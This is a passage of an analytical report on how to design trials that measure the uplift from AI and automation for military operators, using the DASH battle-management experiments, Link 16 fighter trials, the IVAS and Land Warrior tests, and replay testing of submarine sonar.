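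Testers have no standard set of measures for this comparison. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for developmental testers, lists as a challenge that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. The closest thing to a published team result from DASH 2 is the airman's recollection that the process took about 10 minutes in the unaided run and was much faster with the AI, though he did not say how much faster.

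### DASH 3: the best machine against the humans

In DASH 3, held in autumn 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had to produce courses of action, which are plans that combine the chosen weapon with the aircraft, refuelling, jamming and other support it needs. The tools took less than a minute to produce plans, and 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

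This compares A with H. The 49-point gap is between one tool by itself and people who worked without it. Operators did use the tools in DASH 3, but the Air Force has given no validity rate or time for operators and tools together, so T is unknown. If operators approved every plan unread, T would be about 97% in under a minute. If they spent six minutes checking each plan, the whole process would take about seven minutes, making it less than three times as fast as the unaided crews. They might catch the last few bad plans, or spoil some good ones. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a starting point to build from, which suggests a fair amount of human work that the one-minute figure leaves out.

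DASH 3 was lopsided even as a contest between people and machines, and Ohlund was frank about why in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The 97% is the score of the best of six companies' tools, while the 48% describes the people in general. Picking the best tool after the test favours the machines, partly through luck. If all six tools had a true rate of 85%, each measured with a standard error of 5 points, the highest of the six scores would average about 91%. The usual remedy is to choose the best tool on one set of scenarios and score it on another. The larger problem is that the Air Force has not published the other scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether 97% was typical or an outlier.

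The organisers also deliberately took people outside their normal training. They gave them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace, and kept them under pressure throughout. Most of the participants knew Air Force operations in the air, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. In DASH 2, a staff sergeant also told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems.

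Testing battle managers on unfamiliar problems can be justified, because war produces such problems and the Air Force should want to know if its battle managers can't plan across all these domains. But the 48% then partly measures a gap in training, and a course in the other services' weapons might close some of that gap without any AI.

The data were also unfamiliar to the battle managers, who normally work on classified networks with real performance figures for weapons and aircraft. Getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. People and software started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's guidance and spreadsheets of missiles, jammers and their chances of success. Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered this material under pressure, while the best software retained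 all of it. In their own control centre, operators would already know many of the real figures.

I think Ohlund's last caveat most undermines a simple reading of the result, because it concerns work that people did for the machine.

The company behind the 97% tool had normalised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could read. The unaided crews apparently received the original package. Some of the gap may therefore come from the cleaned-up data, which would also help people working without the tool. A fairer comparison would have given the unaided crews the same cleaned-up figures in a searchable table.

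The 97% has two further limitations. The simulation could not fully include weather, and people entered its effects by hand as airfield closures and delays, so DASH 3 may have barely tested the kind of mistake General Claude described. Also, neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who judged the plans, how many there were, or whether the judges knew which came from a machine. If the 48% meant 12 viable plans out of 25, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 67%. Even then, chance would not explain a gap of 49 points, but the judges' expectations might explain some of it.

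The judging was more careful in an older Army experiment. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a test of CADET, a planning aid, on five scenarios from Army exercises. The experimenters formatted CADET's plans to look like those made by human staffs, and nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded both. The grades were about the same, although CADET's plans took about 20 minutes and the staffs' plans about 16 person-hours. The Army also tried the comparison that was not reported for DASH 3. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), one team of eight officers planned by hand while another did the same tasks with CADET and other aids. The experimenters found no sign that the aids encouraged formulaic planning. With only one team in each arm, though, any difference in results could equally be due to the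 teams rather than the aids.

### The 2026 events

In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for the three earlier decisions in one event. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports a participating captain's claim that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now do five or six with the tool. This compares a team with and without AI, but it is one man's account, and his team had an extra week of practice before the later result. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was continuing and that the first trends resembled the earlier successes.

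The July 2026 event came closer to the right design. Crews did baseline runs without the companies' tools and baseline runs with them, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed both as they happened, according to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. That should yield H and T on the same measures. The laboratory also built the "orchestrator" that connected the competing tools to one another. If it logs each tool's recommendations, the analysts could score those too and have A. (Companies and operators saw the results after each trial, which helps them improve the tools but means that the software may not have stayed the same from run to run.)

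The Air Force has released no figures from the event. The laboratory's lead scientist for DASH said the data showed a well-designed human-machine team freeing up operators' attention, but did not say by how much or whether the decisions improved.

### Choosing the baseline

"Without AI" can mean several things, and the measured uplift depends on which one the tester picks. Suppose a battle management crew with a new AI tool clears 12 taskings an hour. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is fairly common.

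| What the comparison crew has | Taskings an hour | Uplift | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current equipment | 6 | 6 | Whether the tool beats carrying on as before |
| Current equipment and one more person | 9 | 3 | Whether the money would do more as wages |
| A searchable database that costs as much as the AI | 10 | 2 | Whether the job needs AI at all |
| The previous version of the AI tool | 11 | 1 | Whether the upgrade is worth installing |

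The same tool could double output against one baseline and add a fifth against another, such as a database. For a decision about whether to buy the tool, the main baseline should be what the crew would use if the government didn't buy it. That is usually the crew's current equipment, in good order and used with the procedures that crews actually follow. DASH 3's unaided arm fell short of this baseline because its operators didn't have their usual networks and data.

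Adding staff is a serious alternative to AI where the work divides easily and time is not too short. Extra staff could not match CADET's speed, because finishing 16 person-hours of planning in 20 minutes would take 48 officers working in parallel without ever waiting for one another. But if a commander has until the next morning, a few more planners might do just as well, and they can also do other jobs.

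A simpler aid is the baseline that testers are most likely to forget, and often the most informative. Much of an AI tool's benefit to a crew may come from gathering scattered information on one screen, which ordinary software can also do. If a crew completes 6 taskings unaided, 10 with a database and 12 with the AI, the AI accounts for only two of the six extra taskings. The two aids need to be compared at equal cost, including the cost of preparing the data, or the results will favour whichever aid had the bigger budget.

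Comparing a new version with the previous one is easy because crews already know the equipment, and it may be enough for a routine upgrade. But it can mislead. Suppose a crew clears 10 taskings an hour without AI, 8 with the first version and 9 with the second. The second version beats the first, but the crew would still do better without AI. Including an unaided arm from time to time guards against this.

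No test budget can cover every baseline. A reasonable compromise is to test people using current equipment without the AI in every scenario, and to test the strongest inexpensive alternative in a smaller set. The tester should write the choice of baselines into the plan before the trial, when nobody knows which one will make the tool look best.

### Keeping an unaided arm that works

An unaided crew is a fair comparison only if it is good at unaided work. Suppose the aided crews have just finished six weeks' training with the AI, while the unaided crews last planned by hand a year ago. The difference in their performance will partly reflect the unaided crews' lost practice, and the AI will look better than it is. Both groups need similar training time, and the unaided crews need recent practice with the equipment they will use in the trial.

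Testing a crew that is out of practice at working without the AI can still show how badly a unit would cope if jamming or a software fault took the AI away. Commanders need to know that too, but the result measures how dependent the unit has become, and a tester shouldn't report it as the benefit of buying the AI.

People may also refuse to work without AI. The best evidence comes from software development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, randomly choosing whether AI was allowed for each task. By February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and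 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

Holding back the tasks where AI helps most makes its benefit look smaller. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 25%, but if the developer holds back three of the tasks where AI helps, the average saving on the other seven is about 14%. METR estimated an 18% saving for developers who had been in the first study and 4% for new recruits, and neither was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away.

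An army can order crews into the unaided arm, and testers choose the scenarios, so a military trial should avoid the worst selection effects, but the army can't make those crews keen to work without AI. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using products from Anthropic, whose AI model Claude had become part of much military work. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff were slow to comply and others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Those offices would make a poor unaided arm, because people who have just lost a tool they liked and are improvising with a spreadsheet don't represent a crew with sound manual procedures and practice in using them.

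Crews in the aided arm may switch the AI off. The War Zone describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. Testers should record such cases and leave them in the aided arm, since some crews will do the same in service. If testers moved them to the unaided arm, they would be comparing willing users with everyone else.

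The easiest time to run an unaided arm is before units receive the AI, while everyone still does the job without it. If testers keep the scenarios and scoring rules, they can reuse them, although old scores become less useful as equipment, tactics and threats change. After fielding, some crews will have to keep practising without the AI so that testers can still run an unaided arm. They need that practice anyway if commanders expect them to fight when the AI fails.

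## Live trials with and without a subsystem

Two American military trials, neither involving AI, tested new equipment by having some participants work without it. In the 1990s the Air Force compared fighter pilots who had a data link with pilots who had only voice radio, and in 2022 the Army compared infantry wearing a new headset with infantry using their ordinary equipment. A tester could use both designs to evaluate an AI component, but would face the same difficulties.

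### F-15s with and without a data link

At the request of Congress, the Air Force set out in the mid-1990s to measure how a data link called Link 16 affected performance in air combat. F-15 pilots fought mock battles, some with voice radio alone and some with Link 16 as well. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005).

With voice alone, a controller in an AWACS radar aircraft reads out the positions of other aircraft, about three every ten seconds, and each pilot must build a mental map from the words. A position more than ten seconds old is nearly useless in a close fight, because a jet has moved too far by then. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry one aircraft's position, and it shows all the positions on a cockpit screen. A pilot can therefore see an enemy that only a colleague's radar has found.

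The measure was the kill ratio, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each friendly one lost.

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

For every 100 enemy aircraft they shot down by day, the F-15s lost about 32 of their own with voice radio and about 12 with the link.

Both arms flew the same type of fighter with similar radars and weapons, and an AWACS directed them in every battle. The opposing aircraft kept the same capability throughout and had only voice radio, so the result applies to an enemy without a data link. Battles ranged from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against sixteen. The kill ratios are averages over all the battles, so they are comparable only if both arms flew a similar mix of battle sizes.

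The day and night results match closely, so they are unlikely to be a fluke. The match doesn't rule out a lasting difference between the arms, such as better pilots in one of them, because that would affect the night results too. RAND believed that training and command arrangements were similar in the two arms, but had no measurements of them.

The project's great strength was its size, more than 12,000 sorties, which the Air Force could afford because pilots flew them as part of their regular training. (If a sortie means one flight by one aircraft, as it usually does, the number of battles was much smaller, since a single battle could take two dozen sorties. It was still a very large trial.)

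### Why RAND could not measure the cause

The project showed that F-15s with Link 16 did much better, but not why. Two Pentagon offices asked RAND to find out, and to check the result against the theory of network-centric warfare. In this theory, a better network lets people share more information, which improves their awareness of the situation. That awareness helps them coordinate, and so win battles. RAND worked through this chain for one imagined battle of four F-15s against four opponents, scoring each step from 0 to 1.

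| Step | Voice only | With Link 16 | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information each pilot has | 0.40 | 0.91 | Calculated from what the radars and radios can do |
| Pilots' awareness | 0.45 | 0.91 | The information score, plus an assumption about memory |
| Pilots' decisions | 0.20 | 1.00 | A judgement, based on interviews, of which tactics the pilots' awareness would support |
| Success in battle | 0.38 | 1.00 | The measured kill ratios, rescaled |

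Only the last row comes from the trial. RAND had no data on what the pilots noticed or decided in the air, so it formally interviewed two pilots who knew Link 16, one of them a key participant in the project, and discussed its findings with four more. Their accounts are plausible, but pilots who remember winning more often may also remember their decisions as better than they were.

RAND wrote that its results were "not fully conclusive because of lack of data", but also that it had validated the theory's overall conclusions. The first description fits the evidence better. John Garstka and David Alberts, who had published the theory, worked for the sponsoring offices and contributed to the study, which is another reason to want measurements. Even asking pilots a few questions after each flight about what they had known and decided would have given RAND much more evidence.

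The interviews showed that pilots with Link 16 fought differently, which complicates the headline figure. With voice radio, half the F-15s normally flew as wingmen, who guarded their leaders against attackers from directions nobody was watching. Link 16 put every known threat on the screen, so wingmen could attack too, and RAND judged that this effectively doubled the formation's firepower. Pilots also fitted in more engagements before they ran low on fuel, and moved into a good position before their own radar had detected the enemy. Some set ambushes, in which one F-15 chased an opponent towards others that had switched off their radars.

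The 2.6-fold gain is therefore the combined effect of Link 16 and new tactics. RAND lacked the data to work out how much each tactic contributed, and it recommended modelling changes in tactics separately in future. The combined figure is useful to a buyer who intends to train pilots in the new tactics anyway, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if an air force installed the link and changed nothing else.

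### A headset that did worse than the old equipment

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, was a headset that Microsoft developed for the US Army. It showed soldiers thermal and low-light images, navigation aids and the view from their rifle sight, and the Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it. In June 2022, an infantry company at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tested it against the night-vision goggles and other equipment soldiers already had.

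DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from its fiscal 2022 annual report, describes a test in which a company of soldiers carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition with each set of equipment on three ranges, by day and by night. They shot individually from a fixed position on one range, moved and fired in pairs on another, and moved and fired in squads on the third.

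The company did better on its missions with the old equipment. On the range for pairs, soldiers with the headset hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches or neck strain, and they preferred the old equipment. DOT&E's summary gives no scores, so it doesn't show how much better the old equipment did, and it has no comparison for the other two ranges.

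Earlier tests had already found faults in the headset's display, low-light sensors and field of vision, which a programme office can treat as work still to do. The comparison showed that these soldiers were better off without the headset, a result that was harder for the Army to accept.

After the trial, the Army still planned to issue 10,000 headsets, in two improved versions, while Microsoft redesigned the headset for full production. It had had permission to buy up to that number since December 2020. Soldiers tried prototypes of the redesign in 2024, at events that DOT&E noted were not meant to be operationally representative. An operational assessment was due in April 2025, but the Army cancelled it that month, approved the transfer of the contract from Microsoft to the defence company Anduril, and decided against testing, producing or fielding any version of IVAS, according to DOT&E's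 *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* for fiscal 2025. Soldier Borne Mission Command replaced IVAS. The nearly 10,000 headsets already made are obsolete and will stay in storage, according to a GAO report quoted in Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*.

### Realism against repetition

Comparing two missions with one provides very weak evidence. If the headset had made no difference, the single mission with the old equipment would still have had a one-in-three chance of being the best of the three. Anything peculiar to that mission, such as a bright moon or a careless opposing force, would look like an effect of the equipment. Practice could also have favoured whichever equipment the company used last.

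More missions would help, but six in each arm would take 36 days of continuous operations. Ranges are much quicker, and they also yield more results from the same people. Take a company with 81 riflemen in nine squads of nine, and send everyone through each event once in each arm:

| Event | Results per arm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting alone from a fixed position | 81 | Movement, teammates, an enemy who reacts |
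| Moving and firing in pairs | 40 | Most of the squad's coordination, an enemy who reacts |
| Moving and firing as a squad | 9 | Long-range navigation, days of fatigue |
| 72-hour company mission | 1 | Real danger |

On a range, the same soldier can also face the same targets with both sets of equipment, which removes most of the effect of individual marksmanship from the comparison. But the headset was supposed to help a company plan, find its way and keep track of its own people over several days, and little of that matters at a firing point. A weight that a soldier barely notices during ten minutes on a range may be intolerable on the third night. So a device could do badly on the ranges and still help on the mission, or the reverse.

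The Army had mixed the two kinds of event from early on. DOT&E reported that at the headset's first trial with soldiers, the Army staged some activities once, as demonstrations, and repeated others with increasing complexity. This is a good way to find faults, but if each round is harder than the last, a change in score could come from the task, the soldiers' practice or the equipment. In April 2021 the Army ran a 48-hour company mission alongside several comparisons with current equipment, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* for fiscal 2021.

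The 2022 result is convincing mainly because the missions, the range for pairs and the soldiers' own accounts all favoured the old equipment. If the ranges had favoured the headset and the missions had favoured the old goggles, three missions would have been too few to show which was better.

The Link 16 project largely avoided this trade-off because its realistic event, a mock air battle, was short enough to repeat and the Air Force was already paying for the flying. Testers of an AI component should look for similar opportunities among crews who regularly train against live opponents. Where the AI works on sensor data, they can also repeat trials by replaying recordings.

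### Fixed or adapted tactics

Every tester of a new subsystem has to decide whether to let its users change their tactics, as the F-15 pilots did, and it is easy to make this decision by accident. In the case of the tank gunner whose display draws boxes around possible vehicles, the tester could tell the crew to keep its old drill, in which the gunner searches the whole treeline and the commander searches it again. Any difference between the arms would then come from the software. But good software might allow a better drill, in which the gunner starts with the boxes and the commander has time to plan the next move, and keeping the old drill would waste that benefit. If the tester lets the crew adapt, the result will be closer to what the army would get in service, but it will combine the effect of the software with that of the new drill.

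*The Land Warrior Soldier System* (Clifton and Copeland, 2008) describes an assessment by Army Rangers, around the start of 2003, of Land Warrior, an earlier system that gave infantrymen a computer, a radio and a small helmet display of where their comrades were. The Rangers received the equipment with no change in tactics and saw no value in it. Augustine, a programme insider who later managed the advisers placed with the system's users, compared this to giving a division in the 1930s a hundred tanks, showing the troops how to start and refuel them, and leaving. The general then in charge of soldier equipment gave a different explanation, that assessments had found serious reliability problems. Both may have been right. A trial arm in which Rangers used the same equipment with new tactics would have helped to separate the two explanations.

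The next comparison, in 2004 or early 2005, matched one squad with Land Warrior against one conventionally equipped squad at Fort Benning in Georgia. The Land Warrior squad trained in using the equipment and in new tactics for it, while the other squad trained only for the tasks in the demonstration. Clifton and Copeland call the event a huge success and say that it helped win over the Army's vice chief of staff, whose support revived the programme. The event is weak evidence about the equipment because each arm had only one squad, as in the Army's test of the CADET planning aid, and only the Land Warrior squad had learned new tactics.

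Adaptation also takes time. In 2006 the Army gave Land Warrior to an infantry battalion at Fort Lewis in Washington State, with training that covered the technical side only. At a demonstration for visitors in July, its scouts complained about the weight, the cables and the unreliable radios, and by August the battalion's confidence had hit its lowest point. The programme office then placed retired sergeants in the companies to help them work the system into their routines, and began changing the equipment as soldiers suggested. Another company gave a successful demonstration in late September, and the battalion commander asked to take the system to Iraq. A trial in July and a trial in October could easily have reached opposite verdicts. (The equipment had changed in the meantime, so better tactics can't take all the credit.)

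The formal user test that autumn did little to settle the question. One company took part, with five soldiers in each squad instead of the intended nine. DOT&E's *Land Warrior* for fiscal 2006 concludes that the system "may enhance" small-unit manoeuvre, but describes no company that did the same missions without it. The battalion took Land Warrior to Iraq in 2007, although the Army had already withdrawn its future funding. DOT&E's *Land Warrior* for fiscal 2007 concludes that the system improved the unit's effectiveness there, especially at night. It also reports that squad leaders and those below them saw limited benefit, and that soldiers did not rely on the system in close combat. These observations show where the system helped, but they cannot show how much it helped because there was no matching unit without it.

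### Including both in one trial

A trial can measure the device and the tactics separately if it varies them separately. That makes four possible arms. The Link 16 project provides figures for two of them, shown here for daytime:

| | Old tactics | New tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 3.10 | Not measured |
| Voice and Link 16 | Not measured | 8.11 |

If pilots with Link 16 and the old tactics had had a kill ratio of 5.0, the link alone would have multiplied the ratio by about 1.6, and the new tactics would have multiplied it by about 1.6 again.

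The other empty cell, voice radio with the new tactics, can be just as informative. If pilots in that cell had scored 6.0, most of the gain would have been available without buying anything. If they had scored 2.0, perhaps because the wingmen went off to attack and left their leaders exposed, the tactics would depend on the link, and it would make little sense to divide the gain between the two. Some tactics can't be fully carried out without the device, so testers can try only the parts that are possible in this arm.

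Four full arms would cost twice as much as two. A sensible plan would use most of the runs to compare crews using current equipment as well as they can with crews using the new device and tactics designed for it, because that is the comparison the buyer needs. A smaller number of runs with the device and the old tactics would give a rough idea of the device's effect by itself. Many of these could take place on ranges or in other short events, if the tactics being tested matter there.

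Unaided crews should get as much training time as aided crews, including time to improve their own drills. The conventional squad at Fort Benning had no time set aside for improving its drills. If only the aided crews spend a month with experts working out better drills, some of what they learn will have nothing to do with the equipment.

Holding tactics fixed is hard. A commander can order wingmen to stay in their guarding role, but can't order a pilot to ignore an enemy on the screen. Testers can fix only what an observer can check, such as formations, who searches which area and who is allowed to fire, and they should check the recordings to see whether crews obeyed. Crews can't easily forget better tactics, so the fixed-tactics runs should come first or, preferably, use different crews.

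Crews who are free to adapt their tactics should settle them during a training period, write them down and keep to them once the scored runs begin. Otherwise the early runs will test the device with one set of tactics and the later runs with another, and the average result may not represent performance with either set.

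## Replaying the same recordings to operators

In a replay test, operators sit at a mock-up of their equipment and work through recorded sensor data. Both arms of the test can face exactly the same enemy in the same conditions, which is impossible in a live trial. The US Navy used this method to compare versions of a submarine sonar system, after a decade of tests at sea had failed to show whether each new version was better than the last.

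The system is called A-RCI, short for Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf Insertion. Its testers describe the software as signal processing, displays and automation, not as AI. But its operators face the familiar problem of having far too much data to examine, and they depend on software to help them find the few signals that matter. A Virginia-class submarine searches for other submarines with six arrays of hydrophones (underwater microphones). Each array covers every bearing, several vertical angles and a range of frequencies, and the screens can't show all the data at once.

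### Why the tests at sea were inconclusive

In a typical test at sea, two submarines search for each other in a set area. These tests are realistic, but *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests*, by Khoury, Clutter and Lillard, reports that they never showed a statistically significant improvement in ten years of upgrades. All three worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation that supports DOT&E.

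DOT&E said in its annual reports for fiscal 2006 and 2008 that there was too little data to show that A-RCI's capability improved from one version to the next. It found that the 2007 version performed much like earlier ones, and it called the 2009 version "not improved or degraded".

The main problem was that the Navy never tested two versions in the same event. It tried one version against one submarine in one stretch of water, and the next version against a different submarine elsewhere. If the second crew did better, the cause could have been the software, a noisier target or water that carried sound further. Each event was also expensive and produced few detections, so the results were imprecise even for the conditions the Navy did test.

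Many tests also went wrong. In March 2008, equipment problems delayed a test in crowded waters, and bad weather then kept the Navy from completing it properly. The Navy had tried to save money by testing during fleet exercises, but DOT&E found these tests inadequate because they too often had lower priority than the exercise or conflicted with its training aims.

### The laboratory test

American submarines can record the raw voltage from each hydrophone before A-RCI processes it. A laboratory can later feed those voltages through any version of the software and show the result to an operator. A recording of the screen wouldn't work, because it would contain the old version's processing. For the same reason, testers of an AI component have to record data where it enters the component.

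The Navy had been replaying recordings for several years, but usually with only a few encounters for each comparison. IDA proposed a larger test, with 120 runs, to compare the 2011 version with the 2009 version. In each run, one sailor from the fleet worked through one recording and declared when he had detected the submarine. The submarine was nuclear or diesel-electric, and loud or quiet, and the data came from one of two types of array.

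The new version got 72 of the runs and the old one 48, because the Navy mainly wanted to know about the new version. By a simple calculation, this imbalance makes the confidence interval for the difference only about 2% wider than an even split would.

Switching the laboratory from one version to the other took about 12 hours. Doing the 120 runs in random order would have required about 58 switches, or 29 days of round-the-clock switching. IDA instead used a *split-plot* design, in which testers do a batch of runs on one version, varying the other conditions within the batch, before they switch to the other version. But anything else that differs between batches, such as a fault in the laboratory, gets mixed up with the effect of the version. Switching back and forth several times reduces this risk.

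The testers chose operators at random and recorded each one's proficiency on a scale from 1 to 20. The Naval Undersea Warfare Center had developed the scale, which reflects experience with A-RCI. The two versions had a similar mix of operators.

Each operator worked through up to six recordings, including a blank one with no submarine. The blanks were meant to measure false alarms, since an operator who reports submarines too readily will also detect real ones quickly. One blank in six would mean about 20 blank runs, with about 12 of them on the new version. Khoury and colleagues give no false-alarm results, which is the most serious gap in their account. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the new displays simply made operators more willing to report a submarine. Twelve blank runs would not have settled the matter, because even if none had produced a false alarm, the true rate could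 have been as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

### Analysing the detection times

The Navy measured the time from when a submarine's signal became available on the screens to when the operator detected it. Some operators never detected it. Suppose four operators use each version on a recording that shows the target for 40 minutes. With the old version, two detect it after 10 and 20 minutes and two miss it. With the new version, all four detect it, after 10, 20, 30 and 35 minutes. A tester who ignored the misses would calculate a median detection time of 15 minutes for the old version and 25 for the new one, so the new version would look worse even though it produced twice as many detections.

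Statisticians treat a miss like this as *censored* data, meaning the tester knows only that the detection time was longer than 40 minutes. Khoury and colleagues assumed that the operator would have found the submarine eventually, and used the time it was on the display as a lower limit on the detection time. This assumption is not always realistic, because a real submarine may move out of range before anyone notices it. A tester should therefore also report the share of targets that operators missed.

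Next, they assumed that detection times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Such a distribution has no negative times and allows for a few very long ones, and it fitted the data well. The curve has a centre, μ, and a spread, σ. For any choice of μ and σ, an analyst can calculate how probable the observed results are. Each detection contributes the height of the distribution at that time. Each miss contributes the probability of taking longer than the c minutes for which the target was on display:

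P(time > c) = 1 − Φ((ln c − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The analyst picks the μ and σ that make the whole set of detections and misses most probable.

To find out what affects detection time, Khoury and colleagues let μ depend on the conditions of each run:

μ = β₀ + β₁ × proficiency + β₂ × version + β₃ × target + β₄ × noise + β₅ × array + interactions

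The interactions allow loudness, for example, to matter more for one type of target than for the other. The median detection time is e^μ, so adding c to μ multiplies the median by e^c.

The coefficient for the version, β₂, was 0.307, and they reported that the new version cut the median detection time by 46%. These figures agree if they coded the old version as +1 and the new one as −1. Switching versions then lowers μ by 2 × 0.307, or 0.614, and exp(−0.614) is 0.54, so the new median is 54% of the old one. (If they had coded the versions as 1 and 0, the cut would have been only 26%.) The same coding gives the effects of the other conditions:

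| Change | Cut in median detection time | 80% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the 2009 version to the 2011 version | 46% | 30% to 58% |
| One step up the proficiency scale | 7% | 3% to 11% |
| From a diesel-electric target to a nuclear one | 51% | 37% to 62% |
| From a quiet target to a loud one | 48% | 33% to 59% |
| From array type A to array type B | 50% | 36% to 61% |

An 80% interval is narrower than the more usual 95% interval, which for the new version would run from about 20% to 64%, still well above zero. No earlier operational test of A-RCI had found a gain from a new version that was too large to put down to chance.

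The table also helps explain the failure at sea, because the type of target affected the median time about as much as the software did. If the Navy had tested the old version against a diesel-electric submarine and the new one against a nuclear submarine, the two effects would have multiplied and the median time would have fallen by about 74%. With the targets swapped, it would have risen by about 11%, and the upgrade would have appeared to make performance worse.

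The intervals may be too narrow because the published model treats the runs as independent, although one operator could supply six of them and several operators worked through the same recording. The model also has no term for the batches. Khoury and colleagues concluded that the new version helped equally in all conditions, but for one combination of conditions the old version's median rested on only three results. A test this size could easily miss a real difference between conditions. They also published the times in arbitrary units, so readers can't tell whether the 46% amounted to seconds or half an hour.

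### Comparing the software with the operator

The model estimates the effects of software and proficiency on the same scale, so a tester can express the upgrade's effect in steps of proficiency. Each step lowers μ by 0.074 and the upgrade lowers it by 0.614, so the upgrade was equivalent to 0.614/0.074, or about 8 steps on the 20-step scale. Both estimates are uncertain, and if their errors are independent, the 80% interval for the ratio runs from about 4 steps to about 20, the full length of the scale. The upgrade was probably equivalent to several steps of proficiency, but a tester can't tell from this test how many.

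If the 7% per step holds across the whole scale, the most proficient operators take only about a quarter as long as the least proficient. An unlucky mix of operators could therefore have hidden the upgrade's effect. If those using the old version had been 8 steps more proficient on average, the two versions would have had about the same detection times. This is a good reason to record proficiency even when a tester can't control it.

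The testers assigned operators to software versions but not to levels of experience, so it would be a mistake to conclude that training an operator up by 8 steps would help as much as the new software. Sailors with a talent for sonar may stay in the job longer, in which case some of the effect of experience comes from talent rather than anything the Navy could teach.

### When no unaided arm exists

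IDA's test compared crews using one version of the system with crews using another. It had no human-alone score, because no one can find a submarine in a stream of raw voltages. When people can't interpret the data without software, such as the processing that turns radar echoes into a picture, testers can only measure that software's uplift over a different version rather than an unaided human.

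Comparing each version only with the one before it can mislead, and here the tester has no unaided arm to guard against this. The nearest substitute would be to include the same reference version in every replay test, with basic processing, a standard display and no automation.

Many AI components do allow an unaided arm, because they add to processing that operators would have anyway. If a program highlights possible submarines on a sonar display, the tester can use the Navy's method almost unchanged, switching off the highlights, leaving everything else alone and replaying the same recordings.

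Recordings also make it easy to get the algorithm-alone score, which IDA's test lacked. The tester runs the automation on every recording without an operator, and logs when it first flags the submarine and how often it raises a false alarm. To compare detection times fairly, the tester should adjust the automation's sensitivity until it raises false alarms about as often as the operators do. If the automation never flags the submarine in a recording, its detection time is censored, as an operator's would be. If the automation uses machine learning, its developers must not have trained it on these recordings.

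Suppose the median detection time is 20 minutes without the highlights, 14 minutes with them and 6 minutes for the automation alone. The uplift is 6 minutes, but operators with the highlights still typically take 8 minutes longer than the automation. They may distrust it, be looking at another part of the display, or be sensibly checking each alert. If the automation alone took 18 minutes, improving the algorithm would probably be the better investment.

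In 2006 the Navy did something similar after A-RCI had performed poorly in tests against diesel submarines. Its analysts went back to the data and found the targets' signals there. DOT&E concluded that operators had lacked the tools or training to detect them. This suggests that the hydrophones were not the main problem, but it doesn't show whether the tools or the training fell short, and the two differ in how much they cost and how long they take to fix. Analysts reviewing the data after a test may also know where to look, so they can find signals that nobody could have picked out at the time. Running a detector without that knowledge on the same data would be a fairer check.

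Training can also distort a comparison between versions. In tests up to the 2007 version, DOT&E found that operators did not consistently use many of the new features meant to improve performance. A neglected feature would score about zero in a replay test, even if it would work well for an operator who knew how to use it.

### What a recording leaves out

The laboratory could play data from only one array at a time, whereas all the arrays operate together at sea. With less to search, operators probably detected submarines faster than they would have on a real watch. They could also expect a submarine in most of the recordings, while real watches often pass without one. Operators had these advantages with both versions, but the test could still overstate or understate the difference between the versions. It could overstate the benefit of a clearer display for one array, which helps less when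 the operator is looking at another. It could also miss the benefit of a version that helps operators choose which array to look at.

A recording also can't respond to what the operator does. At sea, a crew that suspects a contact can turn to hear it better, and the other submarine may notice and turn away. According to DOT&E's A-RCI report for fiscal 2017, a later replay test of the 2013 version found faster detection, but the operational impact was impossible to quantify because neither submarine's movements could change during playback.

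DOT&E agreed that operators performed better with the 2011 version, but judged overall mission performance unchanged. The sonar was still effective only against older classes of submarine in some environments, and not against modern threats. This is compatible with a 46% cut in detection time, because faster detection may still come too late to help the crew, or may not extend to the quietest submarines.

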